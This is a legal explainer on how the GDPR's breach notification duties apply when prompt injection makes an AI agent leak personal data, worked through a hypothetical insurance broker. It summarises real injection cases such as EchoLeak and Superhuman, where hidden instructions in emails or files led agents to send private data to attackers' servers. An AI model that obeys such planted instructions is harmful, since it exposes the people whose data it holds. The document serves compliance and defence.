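# How breach notification and data protection law apply to leaks caused by prompt injection

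## How does a prompt injection make an AI agent leak personal data?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that generates text. The attacker puts instructions in text the model reads, and the model follows them as though they came from the software's owner or user. With a chatbot that can only produce text, the usual result is embarrassment. But an AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read mail, search files and send messages, so an injected instruction can make it send customers' personal data to a stranger.

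Two kinds of law are relevant to such a leak. Data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data secure, and breach notification law requires them to tell regulators, and often the people concerned, when security fails. Both are older than AI agents, as California passed its breach notification statute in 2002 and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016. The familiar cases under these laws are hacked databases, lost laptops and misaddressed letters. A prompt injection is not very similar to any of these, since the attacker may only send an email to an address that accepts email from anyone.

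### What an agent can reach

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. The agent splits a task into steps and uses a tool for each one, such as a database, a mail server or a website. In the guidance's example, an agent notices a business trip in an employee's calendar, contacts hotels, checks the exchange rate and the weather, buys the tickets and forwards the itinerary. It does most of this without anyone approving the individual steps.

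An agent like that needs a lot of access. The AEPD lists email accounts, reports, internal discussions, meeting notes and customer databases, and points out that these hold data about many people besides the employee who uses the agent. It also notes that each time the agent calls an outside service, it sends something out, if only a search term or a web address. The AEPD describes these calls as "de facto partial outputs" and warns that they may contain personal data while remaining invisible to the user and the organisation.

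### Why instructions and data run together

Most software keeps commands separate from the data they operate on, and attackers have long exploited software that doesn't. In the classic attack, SQL injection, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by marking which part of a query is data, so that the database engine can never treat that part as a command.

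A language model has no such mark to separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the model does not distinguish between them and only ever predicts the "next token", the next fragment of text. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the software has fetched all reach the model as one run of text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point, saying that an agent's input mixes instructions and data with no enforced boundary and that, because the model's behaviour is probabilistic, an attacker can get it to mistake one for the other.

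Developers can train a model to rank its proper instructions above anything it finds in a document, and they can label outside text as data. David C argues that these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make, and that prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it has real authority which an outsider can trick it into misusing. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says the problem cannot be solved once and then left alone. Defences have still improved. Simon Willison, a software developer who helped coin the term in 2022, cites an August 2026 evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against the company's newest models in a coding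 agent. Willison would like more independent confirmation.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious commands into the system (Google, 2025). In an indirect injection, the commands are in something the system reads, such as an email, a document or a calendar invitation. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring tool to approve it. The applicant does not need an account on the recruiter's system to do this.

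Indirect prompt injection matters more than direct injection for the law on data leaks. A direct attacker needs some way to use the system, which limits the number of suspects and lets the organisation protect itself by restricting access. A public chatbot with access to customer records would be an exception. An indirect attacker only needs to write something that the agent will later read. If the agent handles a company's incoming mail, anyone who knows the address can try this.

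### Three conditions for a leak

According to Willison, an agent that follows injected instructions can leak private data only when three conditions, which he calls the "lethal trifecta", are all present: the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. An agent that reads hostile mail but cannot open private files has no private data to leak. If it can open the files but has no outbound channel, an attacker will not receive the data but may still corrupt the agent's work, for example by making it write a false summary. Willison holds that removing one of the three conditions is the only reliable protection, and that the outbound channel is usually the easiest to give up.

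Useful agents tend to combine access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and the ability to send information out. The security writer Bruce Schneier remarks in *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft* that this combination is "basically the point of AI agents". In the case he discusses, researchers used a PDF with invisible text to show that an agent in the workplace software Notion could expose a company's client list. An email assistant has all three features almost by definition, because the mailbox is full of private data, strangers write to it, and sending messages is part of the assistant's job.

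An agent can also leak data without sending a message. When a program fetches a page or picture from an outside server, the request can carry data that whoever runs the server can read. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a flaw of this sort, which the company has since fixed, in the email assistant Superhuman. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one untrusted email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of others, including medical, legal and financial ones, to an online form that the attacker controlled. The "sent" folder would have shown nothing suspicious, because the assistant had not sent an email.

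### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Researchers at the startup Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and called it EchoLeak. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The attack begins with an ordinary-looking email to an employee, who does not have to open it. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* says the attack is triggered when the employee asks Copilot about a subject the email mentions, such as the rules on leave or the induction of new staff. Copilot then retrieves the attacker's email along with genuine documents and follows the email's instructions. It picks out sensitive information from the material available to it and writes an answer that makes the employee's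 own software send that information in a request to an outside server, without the employee clicking on anything. Goldman's (2025) *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* reports Aim co-founder Adir Gruss as saying that Copilot also conceals where the instructions came from, so the employee cannot trace what happened.

The leak can happen days or weeks after the hostile email arrives, so the email's date is weak evidence of when the data left. The attacker does not need to know what data the company holds, because the model selects what to leak. Aim stressed that the attack could extract the most sensitive data Copilot could access, which in many offices would mean health or salary details.

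Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Gruss told Goldman that five months was on the very high side, and that it took this long partly because the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn what kind of flaw it was. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the complete fix to May. Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Since Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, customers had nothing to install.

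In May 2026, after EchoLeak, Willison described a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, and opening the message could leak data.

### Whether attackers have taken real data

No one has reported that attackers used EchoLeak to steal customers' data. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected. The catalogue entry, as GCVE (2025) reproduces it, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated three days after the disclosure, that reads "Exploitation: none". Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its type. That description can mislead because, although the product was real and widely used, the theft took place in a researchers' test. They also accept that there was no evidence of attacks on customers.

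In a real attack in February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of a program made by Cline, a company that sells a coding assistant. According to the AI Incident Database's *Unknown Actor Reportedly Exploited Cline's Claude-Powered GitHub Issue-Triage Workflow* (2026), the attacker reportedly used prompt injection against an AI system that sorted incoming problem reports, together with a second technique, to obtain the credentials for publishing the company's software. Cline said it found no evidence that user data had been exposed. But the attacker did obtain working credentials, and different credentials might have given access to a customer database.

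It is harder to say how common such attempts are. In April 2026 Google published a study of injections on public web pages, based on stored copies of a large part of the web. The researchers first removed a large number of false positives, many of them articles and papers about prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that the remaining injections were mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results, notices meant to keep AI agents away and some harmless guidance, but some were malicious. A small number tried to make an AI system send data out. Advanced methods were rare, and the researchers inferred that attackers had not yet "productionized this research at scale", as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

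That is mildly reassuring about web pages but offers little reassurance about email, because public web archives don't include messages sent to private mailboxes. A targeted attacker would surely prefer to use email.

Claims of "no known exploitation" also call for caution in general, because a company can lose data without any record of it on its own systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The researchers reported success in every repeated test. The request that carried the data out came from the vendor's servers, so both the user's browser and the employer's security monitoring could miss it. Whether the company found out would depend on what the vendor recorded and whether the vendor checked.

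### Who answers for the data

The EU's GDPR and the version the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU apply to personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Names, phone numbers and a note about someone's back operation all count. Both laws protect health data, such as the note about the operation, more strictly than most other personal data.

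Under the regulation, the controller decides why and how to process the data. For an agent used at work, the controller is usually the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The agent vendor, the company that sells or hosts the agent, is often a processor. A third company, the model provider, may have developed the language model. The duties these three owe each other depend on their contracts and on what each does with the data.

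The AEPD treats the agent as a means of processing, so the agent itself has no role in this scheme. In the business trip example, the basic data protection analysis would be the same if an office assistant, or an outside travel agency acting as a processor, had booked the hotel instead. A deployer therefore cannot claim that the agent is the responsible party.

Under Article 32 of the GDPR, controllers and processors must always protect personal data with security measures appropriate to the risk. They have further duties once a personal data breach occurs. A processor must inform the controller. The controller must in most cases notify the supervisory authority (the national regulator) within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, and must also tell the affected people if the risk to them is high. American law imposes both kinds of duty, but spreads them across state statutes, federal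 rules for particular industries and the general powers of consumer protection agencies.

A company may have to report a breach even if its security was excellent, and it may violate the security duty by running an agent too carelessly, even before any attacker has noticed the weakness.

### The broker's email agent

Suppose an insurance broker in Ireland uses an AI agent from an outside vendor to deal with its email. The agent can search the files of 40,000 customers to answer questions about policies and claims. It reads a hostile email, follows the instructions inside, and sends the names, contact details and health notes of 1,200 people, including 150 Californians, to an outside address. The vendor tells the broker about the leak 19 days later. The vendor's logs record the outbound requests but not their content.

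All three of Willison's conditions are present: the customer files, a mailbox open to the public, and a way to send data out. Under the GDPR, the broker is the controller and the vendor is most likely its processor. American law also applies because Californians are involved, even though the broker may never have been to the United States.

The logs will cause more difficulty than anything else in the story. On day 19 the broker does not know the figure of 1,200. It knows that the agent made requests to an address it had no business contacting, and that the agent could search 40,000 files. The true number of victims could be anywhere from none to all of them, and the requests alone do not reveal whether health notes were among the data. David C advises operators to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including everything that goes into and comes out of the model. Had the vendor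 done so, someone could simply have read what left. (Such logs would be a second store of customers' health data, with risks of their own.)

The agent searched files that the broker had given it access to and used a channel that the broker had left available. Nobody guessed a password or planted malicious software, so a lawyer for the broker might well question whether there was any breach of security.

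## Is such a leak a personal data breach under the GDPR?

The broker has a duty to notify only if the leak is a "personal data breach", so its lawyer has good reason to dispute that it is one. Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines the term as "a breach of security leading to" the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to that data. The UK kept the same definition when it left the EU.

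The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national regulators sit, has explained this definition in two sets of guidelines. *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) discusses its wording, and *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021) applies it to 18 fictitious incidents modelled on ones that organisations had reported. Neither binds a court, and neither has formal force in the UK, but the regulators who would handle the broker's case helped write them. None of the 18 incidents involves a language model, so anyone applying them to an AI agent has to argue by analogy.

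### The easier parts of the definition

The leak clearly meets most of the definition. Customers' names, contact details and health notes are plainly personal data. They went to an outside address whose owner had no right to them, which the EDPB calls a "confidentiality breach". The fact that the broker still has its own copies is no defence. The EDPB discusses an employee who takes client data to a new business, and notes that such breaches usually leave the database intact, with its content "merely" copied.

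The broker's duty also does not depend on proof that the attacker read the data. In another EDPB case, a public employment office accidentally emails the details of more than 60,000 jobseekers to those same jobseekers. The EDPB rates the risk as high without considering how many opened the attachment.

The leak was also both accidental and unlawful, because the broker never intended it and the attacker had no right to cause it. The EDPB reads "accidental" in Article 4(12) as covering disclosure as well as destruction, loss and alteration. Even if the word applied only to the last three, this disclosure would still meet this part of the definition because it was unauthorised.

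On day 19 the broker cannot yet prove that any data left, because the vendor's logs show requests but not their content. Whether the broker knows about a breach matters for the deadline, but that is a separate question from whether a breach has happened. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company loses a USB stick of unencrypted data and may never find out whether anyone read it. The company still has to notify, because it knows it lost the stick and that loss is itself a breach. The broker, however, still has all its files, so it has to establish that a disclosure took place.

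### The "authorised agent" objection

The broker's best argument that the leak was not a personal data breach is that there was no "breach of security", a phrase the GDPR does not define. The agent had a valid login, the broker had allowed it to search the files and contact outside servers, and every access control worked as configured. On this view, the agent did its job badly and the broker may have processed data unlawfully, but nobody breached security. The text gives this argument some support, because Article 4(12) would not need to mention security if every unauthorised disclosure were a breach.

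That reading is too narrow, because security under the GDPR means more than keeping intruders out. Under Article 5(1)(f), it includes protection against unauthorised or unlawful processing and against accidental loss. The EDPB therefore counts incidents that arise from an organisation's own internal processing as breaches, even when there is no outside attacker. The reference to security still excludes some things. For example, the EDPB says that data being unavailable during planned maintenance is not a breach. A company that deliberately sells its customer list without a legal basis is probably outside the definition too, because the company intended the disclosure, whereas the broker's agent was carrying out a stranger's intentions.

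In the closest of the EDPB's worked cases, someone phones a telecommunications company's contact centre, poses as a customer and asks for future bills to be sent to a new email address. The operator asks for the customer's tax number and postal address, hears the right answers and makes the change. Although the operator had permission to change addresses and followed company procedure, the EDPB treats the incident as a breach, with a risk high enough that the company must tell both the regulator and the customer. The operator closely resembles David C's "confusable deputy".

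The broker's lawyer would gain little by arguing that the telecommunications company at least had an identity check for the caller to defeat, whereas nothing checked where the agent's instructions came from. If having no safeguards took an incident outside the definition, the most careless organisations would have the fewest duties. In another of the EDPB's cases, a drug rehabilitation clinic kept its patient log book in an unlocked place with no access controls, and someone stole it. The EDPB calls this a high-risk breach.

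Two more cases weaken the argument from permissions. In the first, an employee had legitimate access to client data, but only for the job, so copying it for a new business was a breach. Similarly, the broker let its agent search files to answer customers, not to give data to strangers. In the second, a mechanical error causes an insurer's enveloping machine to put two policyholders' letters in one envelope. Nobody attacked the machine or exceeded a permission, but the EDPB still says the insurer should notify the regulator.

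(A case about a supermarket chain looks even more similar at first, because the mail system automatically forwarded messages containing words such as "invoice" to an attacker. It is weaker support, since the attacker had first got into the email accounts and set up the forwarding rules.)

Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, lists both direct and indirect prompt injection as threats "from unauthorised processing", a category for data that someone collects, accesses, uses or discloses without a legal basis, valid consent or express authorisation. This classification is not a ruling on Article 4(12). Under its other category, threats from authorised processing, the AEPD says that personal data breaches can also result when an organisation fails to control an agent's reasoning. A deployer could therefore have a breach to report even if it persuaded the regulator that its agent acted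 with full authority.

So the objection very likely fails, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about how to describe the incident. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026), a draft released for consultation in June, lists 25 options for the nature of an incident, none of which mentions AI. The broker could reasonably tick "Phishing / social engineering", the entry for data exfiltration or the one for an exploited vulnerability. The choice wouldn't change its legal position, but regulators will find it hard to count prompt injection leaks if deployers report them under different headings.

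### Demonstrations, unused flaws and blocked attempts

Most publicly known prompt injection leaks are researchers' demonstrations. If a researcher attacks a test account that contains only invented people's details, there is no personal data breach, however serious the flaw, because no personal data has leaked. The EDPB notes that a personal data breach is only one type of security incident.

If a researcher tests a live system and it returns real customers' records, the leak is a personal data breach, because the researcher had no authority to receive them, even with good intentions. The EDPB seems to expect such cases, as its draft form includes "External non malicious" among the possible causes. The form also lists coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher privately reports a flaw so that the company can fix it, as one way of discovering a breach.

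Good faith does affect the risk. In one of the EDPB's worked cases, an insurance agent receives a faulty spreadsheet that reveals information about two dozen customers outside his remit. He reports this at once and deletes the file. The EDPB says the company only needs to record the breach internally. A researcher who promptly reported and deleted a few records would have a similar but somewhat weaker case, because the agent also had a duty of professional secrecy.

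A deployer may instead learn that its agent had a flaw for several months, as Microsoft 365 Copilot did with EchoLeak, with no sign that anyone used it. Such a flaw is only a weakness, whereas Article 4(12) requires a breach of security "leading to" some effect on personal data. But much depends on why there is no sign. In the EDPB's first case, ransomware hits a small manufacturer whose logs of all outgoing data show that nothing left its systems during the attack, and the EDPB accepts this. In a later case, an employment agency finds malicious code on its website a month after someone installed it. The code could erase the traces of any theft, so the agency knows only that 213 job applications are "possibly affected", and the EDPB treats the incident as a high-risk breach.

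Unlike the employment agency, a deployer with an unused flaw has found no trace of an attacker, but unlike the manufacturer, it may have no logs that could rule one out. The sensible reading is that a vendor's security notice obliges the deployer to investigate promptly but does not by itself establish a breach. The EDPB's draft form offers both "reasonable evidence" that data did not leave and "Not possible to assess" as answers, and a deployer whose vendor kept no useful logs could honestly give only the second.

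An attack can also fail partway. Suppose the broker's agent obeys the hostile email and collects the 1,200 customers' details, but a filter on outgoing traffic stops the transfer. Das (2026), in *Response to Public Consultation*, suggests that the EDPB's form should record how far such an attempt got. Das is an independent inventor who doesn't represent any organisation, but the distinction between attempted and completed disclosure is useful.

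Because the transfer was blocked, nobody outside received anything, so there was no disclosure. It is harder to say whether there was unauthorised access. In the manufacturer's case, the EDPB found unauthorised access even though the data were encrypted and never left, because the attacker's software had reached them. One could argue that the attacker's instructions reached the broker's files in much the same way. The answer makes fairly little practical difference, since the risk to customers would be small and the broker would probably only need to record the incident internally.

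### Leaks to customers and colleagues

Suppose the broker also runs a chatbot that customers use to ask about their own policies, and one customer manipulates it into revealing another's claim. The customer has an account and uses the chat window the broker provided. The AEPD says in a footnote that permission to use an agent does not include permission to attack it. The EDPB takes a similar view of SQL injection, where the attacker also types into a form open to them, and describes such attacks as mainly breaches of confidentiality.

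If the customer extracts only their own file, or the developer's instructions to the chatbot, nobody else's data have been disclosed. *AI in Business Operations*, a briefing by the Austrian law firm E+H, likewise distinguishes a harmless jailbreak (a successful attempt to get round a model's safeguards), which does not trigger notification, from unauthorised disclosure of personal data, which may well be a breach.

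Some leaks do not happen at a single moment. The AEPD describes a slow leak in which someone asks many innocent-looking questions and pieces the answers together. Each answer seems legitimate on its own, so the deployer would have to judge the series as a whole.

An agent can also reveal data inside the company, with no attacker involved. An employee who handles car insurance might ask about a customer and receive health notes that only the medical claims team may see. The EDPB's draft form has entries for incorrect access permissions and for personal data displayed to the wrong recipient, neither of which is limited to outsiders. This can therefore be a breach, although there is little guidance. In its comments on the draft of the worked cases, the EBF (2021), a federation of European banks, said that internal incidents were less clear and asked for an example about staff with excessively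 wide access, but the final version doesn't contain one.

Whether the leak is a personal data breach depends largely on whether the colleague was entitled to see the notes, and that depends on the broker's own access rules. A company without such rules could claim that no employee was unauthorised, but it would be admitting that it had never restricted access to health data, which would make its security hard to defend.

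### Pseudonymised data

Pseudonymisation means replacing names with codes and storing the key to those codes separately. If the broker's agent worked only with coded files, the attacker might receive a note about a back operation and a customer number, but no name. The broker could still look up the customer, but it is less obvious that the attacker has obtained personal data.

The main authority is *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors and passed them in pseudonymised form to the consultancy Deloitte. The EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS) objected that the SRB had not told the people concerned. The Court held that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for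 everyone. According to *CJEU Clarifies Concepts of Personal and Pseudonomysed Data* (Van Overstraeten, Fraeyman and colleagues, 2025), the comments were personal data for the SRB, which could identify the writers, but not for Deloitte, which could not.

The case concerned the duty to inform people about the recipients of their data, so it does not settle whose point of view determines whether leaked data are personal. The controller's point of view probably does. The coded files were personal data in the broker's hands, so its security duty covered them, and that security failed. The attacker's inability to identify anyone would then lower the risk, but the leak would still be a personal data breach.

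The EDPB reached a similar result before the judgment. In its example, someone uses SQL injection to reach the database of a cooking website, where users have arbitrary pseudonyms and the site has stored their passwords in scrambled form. The EDPB says the website must record the breach but need not notify anyone. Data Protection Report's *CJEU Advocate General clarifies when pseudonymised data falls outside the definition of personal data* (2025), which discusses the opinion that one of the Court's advisers gave before the judgment, similarly suggests that a controller could take pseudonymisation into account when deciding whether it has to notify.

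This may not help the broker much. In a discussion paper on the judgment, the EDPB (2025) notes that pseudonymised data remain personal for both sender and recipient if the recipient may have reasonable means of identifying people, for instance by cross-checking other data. The broker can hardly rule that out, because it does not know who the attacker is and a note about a claim may mention a town, an employer and the date of an accident. An agent that answers customers by name can probably also open the key that links pseudonyms to people. If so, pseudonymisation achieves little, because an injected instruction can make the agent leak both the key and the data.

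The UK position is likely to be similar. Slaughter and May's *A shift in the interpretation of personal data in the EU* describes the adviser's reasoning as closer to the UK regulator's than to the stricter view it challenged. The European Commission has proposed amending the EU definition of personal data in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the EDPB repeated its opposition to the change in June 2026. A narrower definition would strengthen the argument that a leak of coded data is not a personal data breach.

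### Breaches and other infringements

A breach does not prove that the broker broke the law, because an organisation can have the security that Article 32 requires and still lose data. A summary that the EDPB published in March 2025 sets out the duty to take appropriate measures and notes that breaches can still occur. But every breach raises the question of whether the controller's security was adequate, because some protection has by definition failed, and the draft notification form has a compulsory question about the measures in place at the time. The EDPB also warns that a failure to notify can itself reveal inadequate security, and that regulators may then penalise the failure to notify and the poor security as two infringements.

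An agent's use of data can also infringe the GDPR without causing a personal data breach. The AEPD lists breaches as one possible result of uncontrolled reasoning, alongside excessive use of data, inaccurate information about people and unlawful automated decisions. If the broker's agent reads a customer's entire medical file to answer a question about a renewal date, the broker has probably used more data than it needed, but no unauthorised person has seen the data. If the broker knowingly lets the vendor use customers' emails for a purpose the law forbids, the disclosure is deliberate and no security measure has failed.

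The EDPB's guidelines describe a breach as a type of security incident. A sentence in the preceding paragraph seems to contradict this by saying that unauthorised or unlawful processing may include any processing that violates the GDPR. Read alone, that sentence would make every infringement a breach, but the description of a breach as a security incident fits the wording of Article 4(12) much better. The broker would therefore have no duty under Article 33 to report the over-read medical file or the misused emails, although a customer could still complain to the regulator about either.

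## When must the deployer notify the regulator and the people affected?

Once the broker accepts that it has had a personal data breach, Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR determine whom it must tell. Article 33 requires it to notify the regulator, which for an Irish broker is the Data Protection Commission (DPC). It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Article 34 requires it to tell the people whose data leaked, also without undue delay, if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. If the broker also sells policies in the UK, it may have to notify the UK regulator separately, under the same thresholds and 72-hour limit.

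Doubt therefore has different effects under the two articles. A broker that cannot tell how bad a leak was can hardly claim that a risk is unlikely, so it must notify the DPC. It must write to its customers only if a high risk is likely, and it may still be unsure about that.

### When the 72 hours start

The deadline runs from when the controller becomes aware of the breach, which may be long after the leak. The EDPB considers a controller aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. It allows a short investigation before the deadline starts running. The controller must begin this investigation promptly and only needs to establish whether a breach has happened. It can find out later how the breach happened and how many people it affects.

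Someone with access to the logs could probably complete the first check for a prompt injection in an afternoon. The broker needs to know whether its agent contacted an address it had no reason to contact, whether an email in the mailbox contained instructions to do so, and whether the agent had been reading customer files just before. Becoming aware of a breach can't require seeing what data left. The vendor's logs contain no content, so under that requirement the broker would never become aware and the deadline would never start.

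The 72 hours include nights, weekends and public holidays, but under a 1971 EU regulation on time limits, the period must include at least two working days.

### When the vendor knew first

If the vendor's knowledge counted as the broker's, the broker might have missed the deadline before day 19, when it first heard of the leak. A 2017 draft of the EU guidance took roughly that position, treating the controller as aware once its processor was. The final version changed this, and the EDPB's current guidelines treat the controller as aware once the processor has informed it. (The vendor has its own duty to alert the broker without undue delay.)

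The DPC's December 2020 decision on Twitter qualifies that rule. A bug in Twitter's Android app had made some users' protected tweets public when they changed their account's email address, affecting at least 88,726 people in Europe. The controller was Twitter's Dublin company, and its American parent, Twitter Inc., acted as its processor. An outsider reported the bug through Twitter's bug bounty programme on 26 December 2018, and the contractor running the programme passed the report to Twitter Inc. three days later. Security staff reviewed it on 2 January, after the holidays, and the company's lawyers recognised a possible data protection problem the next day. But nobody added the Dublin company's data protection officer to the incident ticket, so the Dublin company only learned of the bug on 7 January. It notified the DPC on 8 January.

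The Dublin company argued that it had taken one day to notify, because it had become aware of the breach on 7 January. The DPC held that the company should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, and would have been if its process for passing on news of breaches had worked. The DPC fined the company €450,000 for notifying late and for keeping an inadequate record of the breach.

The decision probably applies beyond corporate groups, even though Twitter Inc. was the controller's own parent and the broker's vendor is a separate business. The DPC was concerned that a controller could otherwise postpone its deadline by having a processor that doesn't follow the agreed procedure, and an outside vendor can cause the same problem.

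So the broker needs to ask when the vendor found out. If the vendor discovered the leak on day 18 and called the next day, the 72 hours start on day 19. But if a vendor engineer recognised the leak on day 4 and the warning sat in a queue, the DPC might decide that the broker should have known by day 5. The 72 hours would then have run out on day 8, eleven days before the broker heard of the problem. The DPC's decision would probably depend on the broker's own arrangements. A broker whose contract required an alert within 24 hours, and which had tested that alerts arrived, would have a much better case than one whose vendor sent warnings to a former employee's address. In either case the broker should notify at once and explain the delay, because Article 33 requires reasons with any notification made after 72 hours.

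### The broker's first week

Suppose the vendor did act promptly, and its message arrives at 10 a.m. on day 19. The broker switches off the agent, asks the vendor to preserve its logs, and finds the hostile email in the mailbox. By that evening, the broker is reasonably certain that customer data has leaked. It could argue that the notification period started then, but a cautious broker would count from the vendor's message, which makes the deadline 10 a.m. on day 22.

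Over the next two days the broker tries to find out which files the agent opened. The broker's document system records this, but the IT contractor needs until day 24 to extract the record, and the broker can't wait that long. Article 33 lets a controller provide information in phases because the facts often emerge slowly, and it requires the number of people and records only approximately and "where possible". On day 22 the broker sends the DPC a first notification. It describes the hostile email and the outbound requests, gives 40,000 as the maximum number of people affected, and lists the data as names, contact details and possibly health notes. It also names a contact person, sets out the likely consequences, and reports that the agent is switched off.

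On day 24 the contractor's records show that the agent opened the files of 1,200 customers in the minutes before the requests. The agent may not have sent out everything it read, but the broker cannot tell what was sent, so it should treat all 1,200 customers as affected and send the DPC a follow-up.

If the investigation had instead shown that the requests were harmless, the broker could have withdrawn its notification. The EDPB says there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach, so notifying early carries little legal risk.

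### Judging risk without the content

"Risk" in both articles means possible harm to the customers, such as fraud, discrimination or embarrassment, judged by its severity and likelihood. The EDPB tells controllers to consider, among other things, how sensitive the data are, how easily the people in them could be identified, and who has received them. The recipient matters a great deal here because someone who plants instructions in an email to obtain customer files presumably wants to use them, whereas a customer who is sent someone else's letter by mistake is usually harmless and may well return it. Once an attacker has readable personal data, it is very hard to argue that a risk is unlikely.

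Encryption will seldom remove the duty to notify. *Comments on the EDPB Template* (Craddock, 2026) quotes the EDPB's guidance that a controller may not need to notify a breach of properly encrypted data if it still has a copy. But an agent must be able to read a file to answer questions about it, so it normally sends out plain text, even if the broker encrypts all stored files.

The vendor's logs don't show what left, but the broker can still put limits on it:

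- The agent's permissions give the maximum, which is 40,000 files.
- Access records, where they exist, show which files the agent opened.
- The length of the outbound requests, if the vendor logged it, limits how much they could carry. A single web address of 2,000 characters can't hold medical notes on a thousand people, though several hundred of them might.
- The hostile email shows what the attacker asked for.

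Replaying the email to a copy of the agent that holds only invented data shows what the agent could have done. It is only weak evidence of what the agent did, because a language model may respond differently each time.

Where the evidence leaves a gap, the broker should assume the worse possibility. The EDPB did this for the employment agency that could not tell whether anyone had taken its job applications, and an agent deployer with no record of content is in much the same position. If the broker also had no access records, it would have little basis for excluding any of its 40,000 customers.

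### Telling the customers

An unknown attacker having the health notes very probably creates a high risk, so the broker must tell the people concerned. Article 34 has no deadline in hours. On day 19 the broker could write to all 40,000 customers, which would alarm 38,800 people needlessly, or wait for the access records and write only to the 1,200. Waiting five days for a much better list seems defensible, but waiting two months would not be, because customers need the warning while they can still act on it, for instance by distrusting a caller who knows the details of their last claim.

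The broker has to tell customers in clear and plain language what happened, the likely consequences, what it has done about the breach and whom to contact. The EDPB wants this sent as a dedicated message, separate from newsletters and routine updates. All 1,200 customers should receive it, including the 150 Californians, because the GDPR protects the customers of a business established in the EU wherever they live.

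Article 34 has three exceptions, and none of them helps the broker much. The first covers data that unauthorised people cannot read, and it does not apply for the reason given above. The second applies if the controller has since removed the high risk, but the broker cannot retrieve files from a stranger, and switching off the agent only prevents further leaks. The third allows a public announcement if contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort, but the broker has everyone's email address. If the broker does not notify its customers and the DPC thinks the risk is high, the DPC can order the broker to notify them.

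### The record

Article 33 also requires a controller to document every personal data breach, including those it need not notify. The record must cover the facts, the effects and the remedial action, in enough detail for the regulator to check whether the controller complied. In the Twitter case, the Dublin company's records lacked that detail. The EDPB recommends that controllers also record their reasoning, especially for a decision not to notify.

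When an AI agent leaks data, some of the evidence can disappear quickly. The vendor may delete its logs after a few weeks or replace the underlying model, and an employee may delete the hostile email. The broker would do well to save the email, the logs, the agent's permissions and model version at the time of the leak, and a record of when each person learned of the problem.

### The EDPB's draft form

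National regulators currently use different notification forms. The EDPB's June 2026 draft would give them a common one. Public consultation ended on 5 August, and the EDPB (2026) said it would then decide when all the regulators should start using the form.

The draft would suit the broker's timetable reasonably well. A controller marks its notification as complete or incomplete, and in an incomplete one it can answer "to be determined" to several questions, including the number of people affected. One option for the type of confidentiality breach is "likely exfiltrated or disclosed (no evidence)". This fits the broker on day 22, since it has good reason to believe that data left but has not seen any of them.

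The EDPB draft requires the controller to enter the date and time at which it became aware of the breach and, if more than 72 hours have passed, to give reasons for the delay. There is also a field for comments on the timeline, where the instructions suggest including the date on which the processor became aware. A regulator reading the broker's form would therefore see any gap of the kind the DPC penalised in the Twitter case.

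No listed incident type quite fits prompt injection, so the broker would have to explain the cause in its own words, using the compulsory text fields for the nature of the incident and the systems and software involved. The form also accepts a copy of a phishing message as an optional attachment, and the broker could include the hostile email there.

Craddock, a data protection lawyer, objects that the form leaves little room for an ongoing investigation and requires some details that Article 33 does not. The first objection is only partly fair, because a deployer can submit an incomplete notification. But the text fields on root causes and affected systems have no "to be determined" option, and companies often don't know these things in the first days. The broker could complete these fields because it has found the email and knows which agent read it. A deployer that had only seen some strange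 network traffic would have more difficulty.

### The Digital Omnibus

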